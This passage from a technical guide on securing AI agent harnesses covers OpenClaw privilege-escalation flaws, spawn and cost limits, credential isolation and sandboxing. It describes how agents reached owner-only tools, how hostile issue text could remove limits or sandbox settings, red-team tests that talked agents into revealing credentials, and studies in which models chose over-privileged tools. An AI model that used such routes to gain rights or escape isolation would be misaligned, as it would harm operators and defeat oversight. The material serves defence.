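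The first involved callers who had permission to write but lacked the owner's rights. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's authorization mismatch allowed write-scope agent runs to reach owner-only tools* (2026), such a caller could start an agent run and use it to reach tools for the scheduler and for the gateway, OpenClaw's control program. OpenClaw reserved both sets of tools for the owner but didn't enforce this consistently during agent runs, which made the agent a confused deputy.

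The second flaw let a restricted child agent control a sibling. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes child agents that ran in a sandbox and weren't supposed to manage other agents, but still had the tool for doing so, the only entry on their tool list that looked unsafe. OpenClaw checked their requests against the parent's scope, so a child could stop another of the parent's children or give it new instructions, which the sibling carried out with its own, wider rights. In practice, a job that can instruct another job has all of that job's rights, so an operator should count them among its own.

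The other two flaws concerned OpenClaw's internal tool server, which accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*, by Cyera, the security company that found the third flaw, explains that the server required a valid token but let the caller state whether it was the owner. Child processes inherited this claim as a setting they could change, so a child with an ordinary token could claim to be the owner and the server would accept the claim.

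The fourth flaw, CVE-2026-53814, affected jobs started by a web request. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53814* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, says such a job could select a command-line program that received the owner's rights on the tool server. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53814* traces this to OpenClaw giving the program the same token it used for the owner's sessions. Anyone with the webhook token could then reach owner-only tools. The reported demonstration used the scheduler, where a change can outlast the job that made it.

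| Flaw | What wrongly determined the caller's rights | Repair | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-jr6x-2q95-fh2g | An agent run that didn't consistently check for ownership | The same owner check in every agent run | 2026.3.1 |
| GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff | The parent's scope | Children at the lowest level lose the control tool by default, and others can control only their own descendants | 2026.3.11 |
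| CVE-2026-44118 | The caller's own claim | Separate tokens for owners and others, with the claim ignored | 2026.4.22 |
| CVE-2026-53814 | The owner's token | A non-owner token for jobs started by web requests | 2026.5.20 |

According to the project's advisory, which Corgea's *OpenClaw* reproduces, the fix for CVE-2026-44118 made the token the only evidence of ownership. This is safer than trusting the caller's claim, but it works only if OpenClaw gives each job the right token, which it failed to do in CVE-2026-53814.

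The four flaws arose because OpenClaw accepted a legitimate caller and then decided what the caller could do without properly checking its rights. In the formula, the parent's set was missing, or the software had replaced it with a wider one. Corgea reproduces another advisory of this kind, CVE-2026-53818, in which callers who weren't the owner could bypass the owner-only policy on the tool server.

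To avoid this, the harness should attach rights to each job when creating it, and every tool should look them up by the job's identity rather than infer them from the parent, the machine or the job's description of itself. Jobs started by the owner need limits too. According to an advisory in OSV (2026), OpenClaw treats the model as untrusted even when the owner starts the run, and the agent can now change only a short list of settings.

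### Old policies and shared credentials

OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes a deliberate choice that weakens attenuation. A child keeps a snapshot of the tool policy that applied to its requester when the child started, so it continues with the old version if the operator later changes that policy. Restrictions on the whole system, the agent and the sandbox still take effect immediately, and OpenClaw looks up the sender's current policy when the child receives a new message from an outside channel.

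A snapshot has an advantage, because a running child can't gain rights if someone later gives its requester more. It also makes the run more predictable. The problem appears when the operator removes a right, perhaps after noticing something suspicious, and a child that is already running keeps it. Shajari's design handles this case by rejecting actions approved under an earlier version of the agent's authority. A harness can combine the two approaches with another intersection:

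rights now = rights at the start ∩ rights under the current policy

The child then gains no rights during the run, and loses a right as soon as the operator removes it. An operator who can't change the harness can stop the affected children or tighten one of the restrictions that apply immediately.

Each OpenClaw agent can have its own stored credentials, but the software adds a shared set as a fallback. An agent uses a shared entry only when it has no entry of its own for that service. No setting turns the fallback off.

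In OpenClaw, an agent can use both the credentials in its own folder and the shared ones. This is a union, whereas attenuation requires an intersection. Deleting a credential from the agent's folder may have no effect because the shared copy is still available. An operator who gives a triage agent no login for a service might reasonably but wrongly believe it has no access to that service. OpenClaw lets operators restrict an agent's tools, but it can't isolate the agent from the shared credentials. The operator has to keep anything valuable out of the shared credentials, or run untrusted jobs in a separate installation with its own credentials.

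### How well software can predict a task's needs

The maintainer of the image converter has only four jobs and can write their permissions by hand. An organisation with hundreds of tasks might want software to predict each task's permissions instead. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this with 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. The possible permissions included reading a database and sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 tasks and tested it on the remaining 100.

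To measure the benefit, Noyan gave each of the 15 permissions a weight from one to three according to its risk. An agent with every permission scored 31. Limiting the agent to its department's permissions cut that score by 27.9% on average, and adding the prediction for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%.

The drawback was a high rate of false denials. The model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, or 23% when combined with the department limits. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11% of tasks but gave unnecessary permissions more often. No configuration met the full standard for practical use that Noyan had set before the experiment, which included a false-denial rate below 10%.

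The 84.4% figure also makes the system look better than it is, because it counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. A system that denied everything would score 100%. The department limits, for example, removed only two permissions that the model had allowed, and the tasks needed both.

Better models may not solve this, because some permissions are too broad. "Read the database" covers both a harmless price list and customers' private details, so an agent allowed to read one can also read the other, however well a model predicts what it needs. This permission accounted for 34% of the remaining excess risk. Noyan recommends dividing such permissions before trying to improve the model. For the same reason, the converter's list has separate rights for a temporary folder and a new branch.

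All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the test doesn't show how the system would respond to an attack. Noyan warns that a misleading task description would lead the system to grant too many rights. This is a serious limitation for event-triggered jobs, whose descriptions often contain text written by strangers.

### What agents do with spare rights

A harness could instead allow a wide range of tools and rely on the agent to choose the least powerful one that works. For *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. They found that six of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases, a result cited by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa.

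Each task offered six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had ordinary rights and three had more rights than the task required. For example, one tool might change an employee's manager through the personnel system, while another might edit the company database directly. The ordinary tools initially returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted it as a failure if the model used a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

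Qwen3-8B, a small model, failed in 64.9% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in fewer than 10%. Errors made the use of powerful tools more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five tasks, but in 35 tasks it turned to one after trying two ordinary tools.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on eight models and got some very different rates. The eight included four of the six models that had originally exceeded 30%. Two of those four exceeded 30% again, but DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 31.8% to 18.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 55.9% to 12.9%. Small differences in the set-up may explain this, so the original count of six models in 11 is less certain than it appears.

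The original measure also misses many unnecessary uses of powerful tools. It doesn't count such a use after the model has tried each ordinary tool once, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. By this measure, Kimi K2.5 failed in 18.0% of tasks in the repeated test, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

The researchers then added a label to each tool showing how much privilege it had. With Qwen3.5-397B, this cut the failure rate from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the share of tasks in which the model used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%, so the labels mostly delayed the use of these tools. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege and retry at the same level reduced that share to 39.3%. Operators can easily add labels and instructions, but these don't replace removing the powerful tools.

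Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without extra instructions. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. For an unattended job that handles a stranger's input, I'd prefer an agent that stops like this to one that finishes by using rights it didn't need.

### Handling false denials and ambiguous tasks

These studies leave out most of the difficult cases. Yang and colleagues discarded tasks where an ordinary tool might not have been enough or the difference in privilege was unclear. This made the results easier to interpret, but real tasks are often ambiguous. An instruction to "reproduce the crash" might or might not include installing the old image library that some crashes depend on, and neither the model nor the harness can determine from those words what the maintainer would allow.

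A false denial can also make the agent look for another way to finish. The ToolPrivBench results suggest that an agent may turn to a more powerful tool when an ordinary one fails, though they concern temporary errors rather than refused permissions. The harness should report a refusal clearly, so the agent doesn't mistake it for a fault and keep retrying. It should also make sure that no broader tool offers the same action.

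When a task needs another right, the harness can send the maintainer a staged request for that right alone. CapScope has a similar option, but Bouras and colleagues switched it off in their experiment, so its effect on safety and completion remains untested.

If B requests network access to download the old image library, the harness denies the request because the ceiling doesn't include network access. The maintainer could add it for the next run, but the script could then also send data anywhere. Downloading the library separately and giving B read access to only that copy would meet the same need without granting network access.

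## Limiting the depth, number, rate and cost of follow-up tasks

Restricting each follow-up task's permissions doesn't limit how many tasks there are. A task that can only read public issues may still start thousands of others with the same access, and each one costs money and uses computing capacity. The harness therefore needs separate limits on the size, rate and cost of a chain of tasks.

| Limit | Failure it stops | What can still go wrong |
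|---|---|---|
| Spawn depth | Children that start children without end | One job starts many direct children |
| Fan-out | One job that starts too many children | Children replace each other, if the limit counts only active ones |
| Jobs running at once | An overloaded machine | A slow chain never ends |
| Run time per job | A job that hangs or keeps retrying | Many short jobs follow one another |
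| Starts per hour | A burst of events or a fast loop | A loop runs just below the limit |
| Total jobs per event | Any growth within one chain | A few jobs cost a great deal |
| Total spending per event | Expensive jobs | Many events each stay within the limit |
| Expiry date for scheduled jobs | A forgotten entry that runs for years | The job does harm before it expires |

Operators need to combine several of these limits. For example, a job that schedules one copy of itself every night has a single child, runs alone and finishes quickly, so limits on fan-out, jobs running at once, run time and starts per hour never affect it. A limit on depth, total jobs or total spending would end that chain, but only if the harness carries its counts over from one night to the next. An expiry date would also end it.

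The harness also needs a rule for what happens at each limit. If too many jobs are running, the next one can wait in a queue. But if a chain has used up its total allowance, the harness should refuse further jobs, because a queued job would still exceed the limit later.

### How fast a chain can grow in OpenClaw

By default, OpenClaw lets each job have five active children, and it lets children start their own children down to depth 5. If every job above the last level starts five children, the first job has this many descendants:

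5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

With a maximum depth of 2, the total is 5 + 25 = 30 jobs. The last level always contains most of the jobs, so lowering the maximum depth from 5 to 4 would remove 80% of the total.

OpenClaw's default depth was 1 in February 2026, so children couldn't start their own children unless the operator changed the setting. The default was still 1 in July, and OpenClaw recommended depth 2 for most uses. By September the default was 5. The September pages that describe the new default give no reason for it and no longer recommend depth 2.

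If an operator never sets the depth limit, the installed version's default applies. OpenClaw also applies the current limit to existing sessions, so raising it gives sessions that couldn't start child sessions the tools to do so. Setting the depth explicitly in the configuration is safer than relying on the default.

How long 3,905 jobs would take depends on how many can run at once, which OpenClaw changed between September and October. The September version of OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* describes one queue for all child jobs, with eight running at a time. If each job ran for 15 minutes, at most 32 could finish per hour, and the whole chain would take about 122 hours. A maintainer who checked the machine every morning would have had several chances to notice it.

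By October, OpenClaw had given each session its own queue of eight. A session can have only five active children, so its queue never fills at the default settings, and no limit covers the whole installation. If each job took 15 minutes and started its children just before finishing, all 3,905 jobs would be done in 75 minutes. If each job started its children immediately, nearly all could run at the same time. The machine's memory or the model provider's limits would probably slow the chain before that happened, but the operator didn't choose those limits.

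OpenClaw removed another limit in the same period. In September, it blocked new child jobs once 50 finished results were waiting for delivery, to protect against unlimited fan-out. In October, undelivered results no longer blocked new work.

Separate queues prevent one busy conversation from delaying another and a parent from blocking its own children. With a single queue, five children and three grandchildren could fill all eight places while waiting for jobs that had no place to run, but only if waiting parents kept their places. OpenClaw's parents end their turn and pause while they wait, which suggests that they give up their places, but the documentation doesn't say so. If they kept them, the September chain would have taken longer than 122 hours or stalled.

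### Why a limit on active jobs isn't a total

OpenClaw's limit of five covers only active children, so a parent can start another as soon as one finishes, and the total can exceed 3,905. A single parent whose children each take 15 minutes could start 20 an hour, or 480 a day, without exceeding the limit or going deeper than depth 1.

The September version of OpenClaw could undercount a parent's active children. It stopped counting a job with no recorded end after two hours, or after the job's time limit plus a short grace period if that was longer. This was meant to exclude jobs that had died without a recorded end, but it could also exclude a slow job that was still running, and the parent could then start a sixth child. The October version keeps counting a job for as long as it can confirm that something is running it.

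The 15-minute limit in these calculations comes from a sample configuration. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference* lists no time limit by default. An operator can set a default limit, but a parent agent can override it for each child it starts, and a value of 0 removes it. A parent under a stranger's influence could therefore remove the limit for its children.

A limit on a parent job's run time doesn't stop its child jobs. In OpenClaw, for example, child jobs continue after their parent finishes or times out. So the whole chain needs its own deadline, which the harness applies to every job in it.

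Some systems do limit the lifetime total. OpenClaw's Swarm feature, which runs large groups of child jobs, allows at most 200 jobs over a group's lifetime, a limit OpenClaw calls the "runaway-spawn backstop". It also allows 32 jobs to run at once and 50 to be live, including queued jobs.

Anthropic's Claude Code, by contrast, has let child agents start their own child agents since June 2026. Anthropic limits these chains to five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". By default, a session can run 20 child agents at once. Sessions also had a limit of 200 child agents in total, but Anthropic removed it in August so that long sessions could keep starting new ones.

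That objection is fair for a lifetime limit on a session, since a person may work in the same session for days and give it many unrelated tasks. It is much weaker for a job started by an outside event, because the harness can count from the event instead of the session, so the next issue gets a new allowance.

### Keeping the count in the harness

The harness has to keep these counts itself. If it instead told each job in its instructions that it was at depth 2 of 3 and relied on the job to pass the next number to its children, a model might omit the number, or a hostile issue might contain an instruction to write 0. OpenClaw's tool server had a similar flaw when it let callers state whether they were the owner.

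Instead, the harness should store each job's depth and deadline when it creates the job, and work out the child's values from them:

depth(child) = depth(parent) + 1

deadline(child) = the earlier of deadline(parent) and start time + time limit

The harness compares the new depth with the maximum before it starts the child. A job at the maximum depth shouldn't have the tool for starting children, which is how OpenClaw enforces its limit.

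Limits on totals need different treatment. If an event has ten jobs left and the harness copies that number to each of five children, the children can start 50 jobs between them. The harness can instead divide the ten among the children, but then one child may run out while another has jobs to spare. For a single workstation, the simplest solution is one shared counter for the event, which drops by one with each new job. One child could still use up the shared allowance, though a fan-out limit reduces that risk.

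As with single-use approvals, the harness must check the counter and subtract from it in one indivisible step, so that two jobs can't both take the last place.

The counters also have to survive a restart. OpenClaw resumes interrupted child jobs when its control program restarts, so a job that crashes the program could cause a loop of crashes and restarts. To guard against this, the September version stopped resuming a child job that had needed recovery several times in quick succession. If the harness kept its counters only in memory, each crash would also reset them and let the chain use its full limits again.

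### How a new event or a timer resets the count

Even a harness that counts correctly can lose track of a chain when a job acts through another service. In the first version of the image converter's chain, job A's label started job C through a GitHub event, which contains nothing that identifies A's chain. A harness that treats every incoming event as the start of a new chain would give C a depth of 0 and a full budget, although C is a follow-up task of A.

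To keep the count, the harness can record what each chain does outside the machine:

1. When it carries out a job's staged request, it saves the identifier of the comment, label or branch it created, together with the chain's identifier.
2. When an event arrives, it checks whether the event concerns something on that list.
3. If so, any job the event starts belongs to the old chain and uses what remains of its allowance.
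4. If not, but the agent's own account caused the event, the harness refuses it, because the record is incomplete.
5. Any other event starts a new chain.

The list has to stay in the harness because, if the chain's identifier were only in the text of a comment, someone could delete it to get a new allowance or copy it to use up another chain's allowance.

A timer causes the same problem when the scheduled job starts in a fresh session. The harness should write the scheduler entry itself and include the chain's identifier, the new job's depth and an expiry date. The total stays in the shared counter, so copying an entry doesn't grant another allowance.

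According to OpenClaw's July documentation, child jobs never get the scheduling tool, at any depth, so they can't use a timer to get around the limits. But in November, OpenClaw described an exception for children that a parent creates as visible sessions, which a user can open and type in. The built-in tool restrictions for child jobs don't apply to these sessions, but the limits on depth and number do, as do any restrictions the operator has configured. The operator should therefore explicitly deny the scheduling tool to child jobs.

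### Two agents that keep triggering each other

Suppose a project has a triage agent that answers every new comment on an issue, and someone adds a support agent that does the same. When a user writes a comment, both agents reply. Each reply is a new comment that triggers the other agent, so the exchange continues until something stops it. Limits on child tasks or job length don't help, because neither agent starts a child task and every job is short. Keeping a list of events already handled doesn't help either, because each comment is new.

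The log of such a loop might look like this:

| Time | Who wrote the comment | Job it started | Recorded depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00:05 | A user | Triage | 0 |
| 02:00:50 | Triage agent | Support | 0 |
| 02:01:36 | Support agent | Triage | 0 |
| 02:02:21 | Triage agent | Support | 0 |
| 02:03:07 | Support agent | Triage | 0 |

After the first line, two automated accounts take turns commenting on the same issue, and no person comments in between. The gaps are nearly equal because each lasts about as long as one job. The depth stays at 0 because the harness treats every comment as the start of a new chain. An operator can set an alert for, say, four automated events in a row on one issue. If the agents open new issues instead of commenting, the log shows a steady series of new issue numbers, so the operator should also count events by account.

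GitHub's rule for events created with `GITHUB_TOKEN`, described earlier, stops most such loops at the first step, without a counter. It wouldn't help the image converter, because the agent's labels and comments come from its own GitHub account and would trigger workflows like any other user's.

Amazon's Lambda, a service that runs short programs in response to events, passes tracing information along with each event to count how many times a program has run in the same chain. It stops the chain after about 16 runs of the same program. The count continues only through services that pass this information on, so a loop that goes out to GitHub and returns as a new web request would start again from zero.

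In Docker's tool for running teams of agents, an agent can't delegate a task to another agent that is already part of the active chain. If agent A delegates to B and B tries to delegate back to A, the tool rejects the second request with an error that identifies the cycle. It also limits chains to ten levels. The cycle check catches a loop on its first turn, well before a depth limit would, but it also blocks useful exchanges, such as a reviewer returning code to the agent that wrote it.

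When one agent sends a message to another, OpenClaw lets the two take turns replying, and its *Session Tools* gives a limit of five turns. Neither this limit nor Docker's check counts comments on GitHub, so both work only while the agents communicate through the harness.

### Limits per hour, per day and per run

A limit on starts per hour is useful when the harness has lost the record of which job caused which, because the limit doesn't need it. It slows a loop but doesn't end it, since a limit of ten starts an hour still allows 240 a day.

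For its cloud routines, Anthropic limits the number of GitHub events per hour, both for each routine and for each account, and the number of runs an account can start per day. A recurring schedule can run at most once an hour. The documentation doesn't give numbers for the event and run limits, but users can see their own on their account page.

The daily limit doesn't count runs that a user schedules for a single time, although they do use the account's subscription allowance. If an organisation has turned on usage credits, runs above the limit continue at a metered price, so a loop can keep running and adding charges. However, a single-time schedule disables itself after it runs. Anthropic also hides its scheduling command inside cloud sessions, where routines run, so a routine can't use that command to schedule its own successor.

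Each matching GitHub event starts a separate session, so two updates to one pull request start two sessions. A routine that responds to every update and then pushes a change to the same pull request could trigger itself. The documentation doesn't specify whether the service ignores a routine's own changes, so an operator should test this or choose a narrower event, such as the opening of a pull request.

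GitHub Agentic Workflows limit writes per run instead. GitHub's example allows three pull requests per run, which stops a single run from flooding maintainers with proposals, but a workflow that runs every hour could still open 72 in a day. An operator has to multiply the per-run limit by the number of runs to find the total allowed.

### Stopping a chain before it spends too much

The number of jobs is a poor guide to their cost, because the model usually receives the whole conversation again each time the harness calls it. Suppose the first call contains 10,000 tokens and every later call adds 2,000. The total input for *n* calls is:

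input tokens = 10,000*n* + 1,000*n*(*n* − 1)

A job that makes five calls uses 70,000 input tokens, while one that makes 30 calls uses 1,170,000, almost 17 times as many tokens for six times as many calls. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the difference in cost, but an operator can ignore the discount when setting a limit.

Several systems report what child jobs cost. OpenClaw can estimate a child's cost if the operator has entered the model's prices, but OpenClaw includes the estimate in the message it sends when the child has finished, which is too late to stop that child. Docker's *background agents* describes a display that adds the cost of each background task to the session's total. An operator needs such a total for the whole chain, and the harness has to check it before every model call:

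highest cost of the next call = input tokens × input price + output limit × output price

If a model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a call with 30,000 input tokens and a limit of 4,000 output tokens can cost at most $0.15. Before making the call, the harness reserves that amount from the event's budget, or stops the job if less remains. After the call, it returns whatever wasn't spent. Without the reservation, several jobs running at once could each pass the budget check and together overspend.

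### Limits for jobs A to D

The table estimates the image converter's cost at the same prices, using the formula for input and assuming 800 output tokens per call. The prices are assumptions for the example, and the maintainer should replace them with the current prices of the chosen model.

| Job | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Estimated cost | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
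| A, triage | 5 | 70,000 | 4,000 | $0.27 | $0.50 |
| B, reproduction | 5 | 70,000 | 4,000 | $0.27 | $0.50 |
| C, fix | 30 | 1,170,000 | 24,000 | $3.87 | $5.00 |
| D, re-check | 5 | 70,000 | 4,000 | $0.27 | $0.50 |
| All four | 45 | 1,380,000 | 36,000 | $4.68 | $6.50 |

At $0.27 per job, a chain with OpenClaw's 3,905 descendants would cost about $1,054, and one with 30 descendants would cost $8.10.

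The maintainer also sets a maximum depth of 1 and allows at most four jobs per issue. The harness starts B, C and D after the checks described earlier, and counts all three as children of A. None of the four jobs can start another job itself. The workstation runs at most two jobs at once across all issues.

| Job | Depth | Time limit | Starts allowed | When the permission to start expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
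| A, triage | 0 | 5 minutes | One per issue, and ten per hour across all issues | An hour after the event arrives |
| B, reproduction | 1 | 10 minutes | One per issue | A day after the maintainer approves it |
| C, fix | 1 | 30 minutes | One per issue | A day after the maintainer adds the label |
| D, re-check | 1 | 10 minutes | One per issue | 03:00 on the night of the re-check |

D's expiry time matters because a workstation may be asleep at 02:00. Without an expiry time, the scheduler might run the stranger's script when the maintainer wakes the machine in the morning.

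These numbers are starting points, and the maintainer can adjust them after seeing how long normal jobs take. If C reaches a limit halfway through a difficult fix, the harness should keep the unfinished branch and report which limit was reached. The maintainer can then approve a second attempt with its own budget.

Limits per issue don't protect against someone who opens many issues. Ten triage jobs an hour would cost about $65 a day, so the maintainer adds a daily budget of $10 for triage, enough for 37 issues at the estimated cost. Later issues wait for the maintainer to read them. B, C and D have a separate budget so that a stranger can't file worthless reports that use up the money for a fix the maintainer has already approved.

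The harness counts B as one job, however many programs the reporter's script starts. Those programs make no model calls and don't appear in any of these totals. A program that detaches itself from the script could keep running after the harness ends B at ten minutes, unless the sandbox stops every process inside it.

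## Isolating the jobs from the host machine

The harness can't monitor what the reporter's script does once it is running. NVIDIA explains that a harness can inspect a command before starting it but can't control the programs that the command launches. The operating system can restrict every process in a sandbox, however the process started, so protection for the host has to come from the operating system or a separate machine.

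| Part of the host | What a hostile job could do with it |
|---|---|
| Home directory | Read private documents and unrelated source code, or change files that run automatically |
| Keys and tokens | Log in to other machines, or publish packages in the maintainer's name |
| Browser sessions | Copy the cookies that keep the maintainer logged in to websites |
| Local network | Contact routers, storage drives and computers that strangers can't reach from outside |
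| Background services | Send instructions to programs that have wider rights than the job |
| Processor, memory and disk | Slow the machine down, crash it or fill its disk |

Background services are easy to overlook. Docker, which runs containers, has one that accepts commands through a special file called a socket, and a job that can use this socket can usually take control of the whole machine. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* says that the software blocks sandbox access by default to the socket and to credential folders such as `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and `~/.npm`. Such lists tend to have gaps, and this one omits `~/.mozilla`, where Firefox has long kept its profiles on Linux. OpenClaw therefore also blocks every folder outside the agent's workspace unless the operator overrides the rule.

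### Five kinds of isolation

The options differ mainly in whether the job shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that gives programs access to files, memory and the network.

| Isolation | What it shares with the host | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The kernel, installed programs, the network, background services and any file that all accounts can read | Files with the wrong permissions, or the whole machine if the job gains administrator rights |
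| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, usually the user's account, and whatever the policy allows | Everything the account can reach, or the whole machine after a kernel flaw |
| Container | The kernel, and any folders or networks the operator connects | The connected folders, or the whole machine after a kernel flaw |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware, the software that divides it up, and any shared folder | The shared folder, or the host after a flaw in that software |
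| Separate computer | A network connection and the credentials for it | Everything on that computer, and whatever it can contact |

Running a script under a separate account stops it from directly using the maintainer's rights, if the file permissions are correct. But the script can still contact the local network and any service that accepts connections from the same machine.

An operating-system sandbox can also restrict those connections. On Linux, namespaces give a process its own view of the files, processes and network. Landlock limits which files the process can open, and seccomp blocks selected requests to the kernel. On a Mac, Seatbelt enforces a list of permitted operations. NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH keys* describes NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw that combines Landlock, a container and a separate account. The agent can't change the file rules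 once the sandbox exists.

GitHub (2026) made a similar sandbox for Copilot on local machines generally available in October. It translates one policy into the native controls of Windows, macOS or Linux. According to GitHub's September announcement (2026), the sandbox is off by default in the Copilot app, but a sandboxed command fails if the system can't enforce the policy. An unattended job needs commands to fail in this case, because nobody would notice a warning that the command had run unprotected.

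The controls still differ between systems. According to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale*, the September preview couldn't separately block the local network for shell commands on Linux. Copilot could also offer to run a refused command outside the sandbox, unless an administrator had disabled that option. OpenClaw has a similar exception, called elevated mode. The operator should turn off both exceptions for jobs that strangers can trigger.

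A container combines several of these kernel features with its own set of installed files. OpenClaw's containers have no network by default, can't change their system files, and have none of the special privileges that Linux can give a process. But OpenClaw calls its sandbox "not a perfect security boundary". An escape through a kernel flaw would reach the host, because the container and the host share the same kernel. gVisor reduces this risk by handling many of the container's kernel requests itself. NVIDIA considers gVisor better than an ordinary container but potentially weaker than a full virtual machine.

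A virtual machine has its own kernel. Docker (2026) describes small virtual machines that GitHub Agentic Workflows has supported since July. Inside one, the agent can have administrator rights and run its own containers, because each machine has a private Docker service. The project folder is the only connection to the host's files, but a job can still do harm through it if a host program later runs something the job wrote there.

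OpenClaw can send commands and file operations to a separate computer over SSH. It copies the workspace there once and doesn't automatically copy changes back. This protects the workstation's files, but the operator has to collect the results, and later edits on the workstation don't reach the agent until someone recreates the sandbox. The second computer shouldn't hold valuable keys or share an unrestricted local network with the workstation.

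For job B, I'd choose a small virtual machine, because the job's purpose is to run a stranger's code. NVIDIA says the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with that of calling a model. Starting a new sandbox can still be slow. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that starting the container and agent took 31–48% of the total time across 144 coding tasks. Much of that came from how the study's container software prepared large images, so the figure may not apply to virtual machines. For a bug report, a wait of a few minutes is acceptable.

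### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's red team lists three controls that it considers mandatory for coding agents and six that it recommends.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to approved destinations | Mandatory | An attacker could otherwise control the machine remotely or send data out |
| Block writes outside the job's folder | Mandatory | Files elsewhere may run automatically or redirect data to an attacker |
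| Block writes to agent configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | These files can start programs outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the job's folder | Recommended | An attacker could find secrets and learn how the machine is set up |
| Put the whole harness and everything it starts in the sandbox | Recommended | Hooks, plug-ins and tool servers often run outside it |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | A flaw in a shared kernel can expose the whole host |
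| Ask again each time an action would break the isolation | Recommended | An old approval could cover a later, hostile action |
| Supply only the secrets a task needs | Recommended | Jobs often inherit keys that they never use |
| Delete and recreate the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Secrets, code and useful tools build up inside it |

The order reflects a reasonable assumption that a secret is less useful to an attacker if the job can't send it anywhere, but an agent that replies to strangers can send data out in its replies. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes red-team tests in which network controls prevented direct theft, so the testers persuaded the agents to reveal credentials in the chat. Blocking reads outside the job's folder should therefore be mandatory for any chain that ends in a public reply, as job A's does.

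The same tests support the emphasis on network controls. Where these controls worked, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable than connecting directly to the machine. The testers could regularly get around defences that relied on a model, including instructions to avoid dangerous actions and a second model that judged requests.

NVIDIA's nine controls don't include limits on processor, memory or disk use. A script that complies with all nine could still make the workstation unusable, so the operator has to set those limits separately.

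### How GitHub keeps credentials away from the agent

GitHub's workflow machines normally let every program in a job see the same files, environment variables and tokens. In its account of Agentic Workflows, GitHub describes how it separates the agent from the credentials:

1. The agent runs in its own container, on a private network that connects it to a firewall.
2. The container shows the host's installed programs in a read-only view, so the agent can use the compilers and other tools already there. Empty folders cover selected paths to hide their contents.
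3. The firewall allows connections only to domains on the operator's list.
4. When the agent needs the model, it sends the request to a proxy in a separate container. The proxy adds the model provider's key and forwards the request.
5. When the agent needs another tool, it sends the request to a gateway, which holds the credentials for the tool servers and starts those servers in containers of their own.

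The agent can use the model and tools without receiving their keys. The keys are in different containers, so the agent shouldn't be able to read them from programs running alongside it, as the agent did in the Copilot attack described earlier.

A proxy protects the key but doesn't stop hostile code from using the proxy itself. GitHub warns that the model proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. If job B's script could contact such a proxy, it could make model calls at the maintainer's expense that the harness wouldn't count. The proxy would need its own spending limit, or the script would need to run where it can't contact the proxy.

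This design is riskier on a maintainer's workstation than on GitHub's temporary machines. GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* lists the home directory, the project folder and `/tmp` as writable, and only the system folders as read-only. The home directory contains little of lasting value on a temporary machine, but most of what needs protection on the workstation. Hiding selected paths is also riskier there, because the job can read anything the operator forgets to hide. It is safer to start with no files and add what the job needs.

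GitHub's pages are also inconsistent about whether the container receives all of the machine's environment variables or only some, so an operator shouldn't put a secret in any of those variables.

The design relies on the kernel, container software, firewall and gateway all working correctly, and on how the operator writes the workflow. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the full release to 28 October. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections don't cover write permissions an operator grants directly or custom jobs the operator adds. A follow-up task in a custom job may therefore run without its parent's isolation.

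### Whether a child gets its parent's sandbox

If a sandboxed job can start a child outside the sandbox, it can bypass its restrictions by giving the child the forbidden work. OpenClaw blocks sandboxed parents from starting unsandboxed children. It also hides the option to start external agents, such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, from sandboxed parents.

A parent outside the sandbox has more freedom. When it starts a child, it can choose between two settings, `inherit` and `require`. The difference matters when the agent chosen for the child has no sandbox of its own:

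| Parent | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In a sandbox | `inherit` or `require` | OpenClaw refuses to start the child |
| On the host | `inherit`, the default | The child runs on the host |
| On the host | `require` | OpenClaw refuses to start the child |

Suppose the maintainer used OpenClaw for the original chain, in which A starts B. Job A might run on the host because it has no shell and seems harmless. With `inherit`, B could run the reporter's script on the host. Setting `require` would prevent this, but the parent agent chooses the setting in its tool call, so a hostile issue could cause A to omit `require`.

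The operator should therefore make the choice in the configuration. B can have its own agent profile with its sandbox set to `all`, which covers every session. A's list of permitted children should contain only that profile, and `requireAgentId` should be on, so that A can't start a child without naming a profile.

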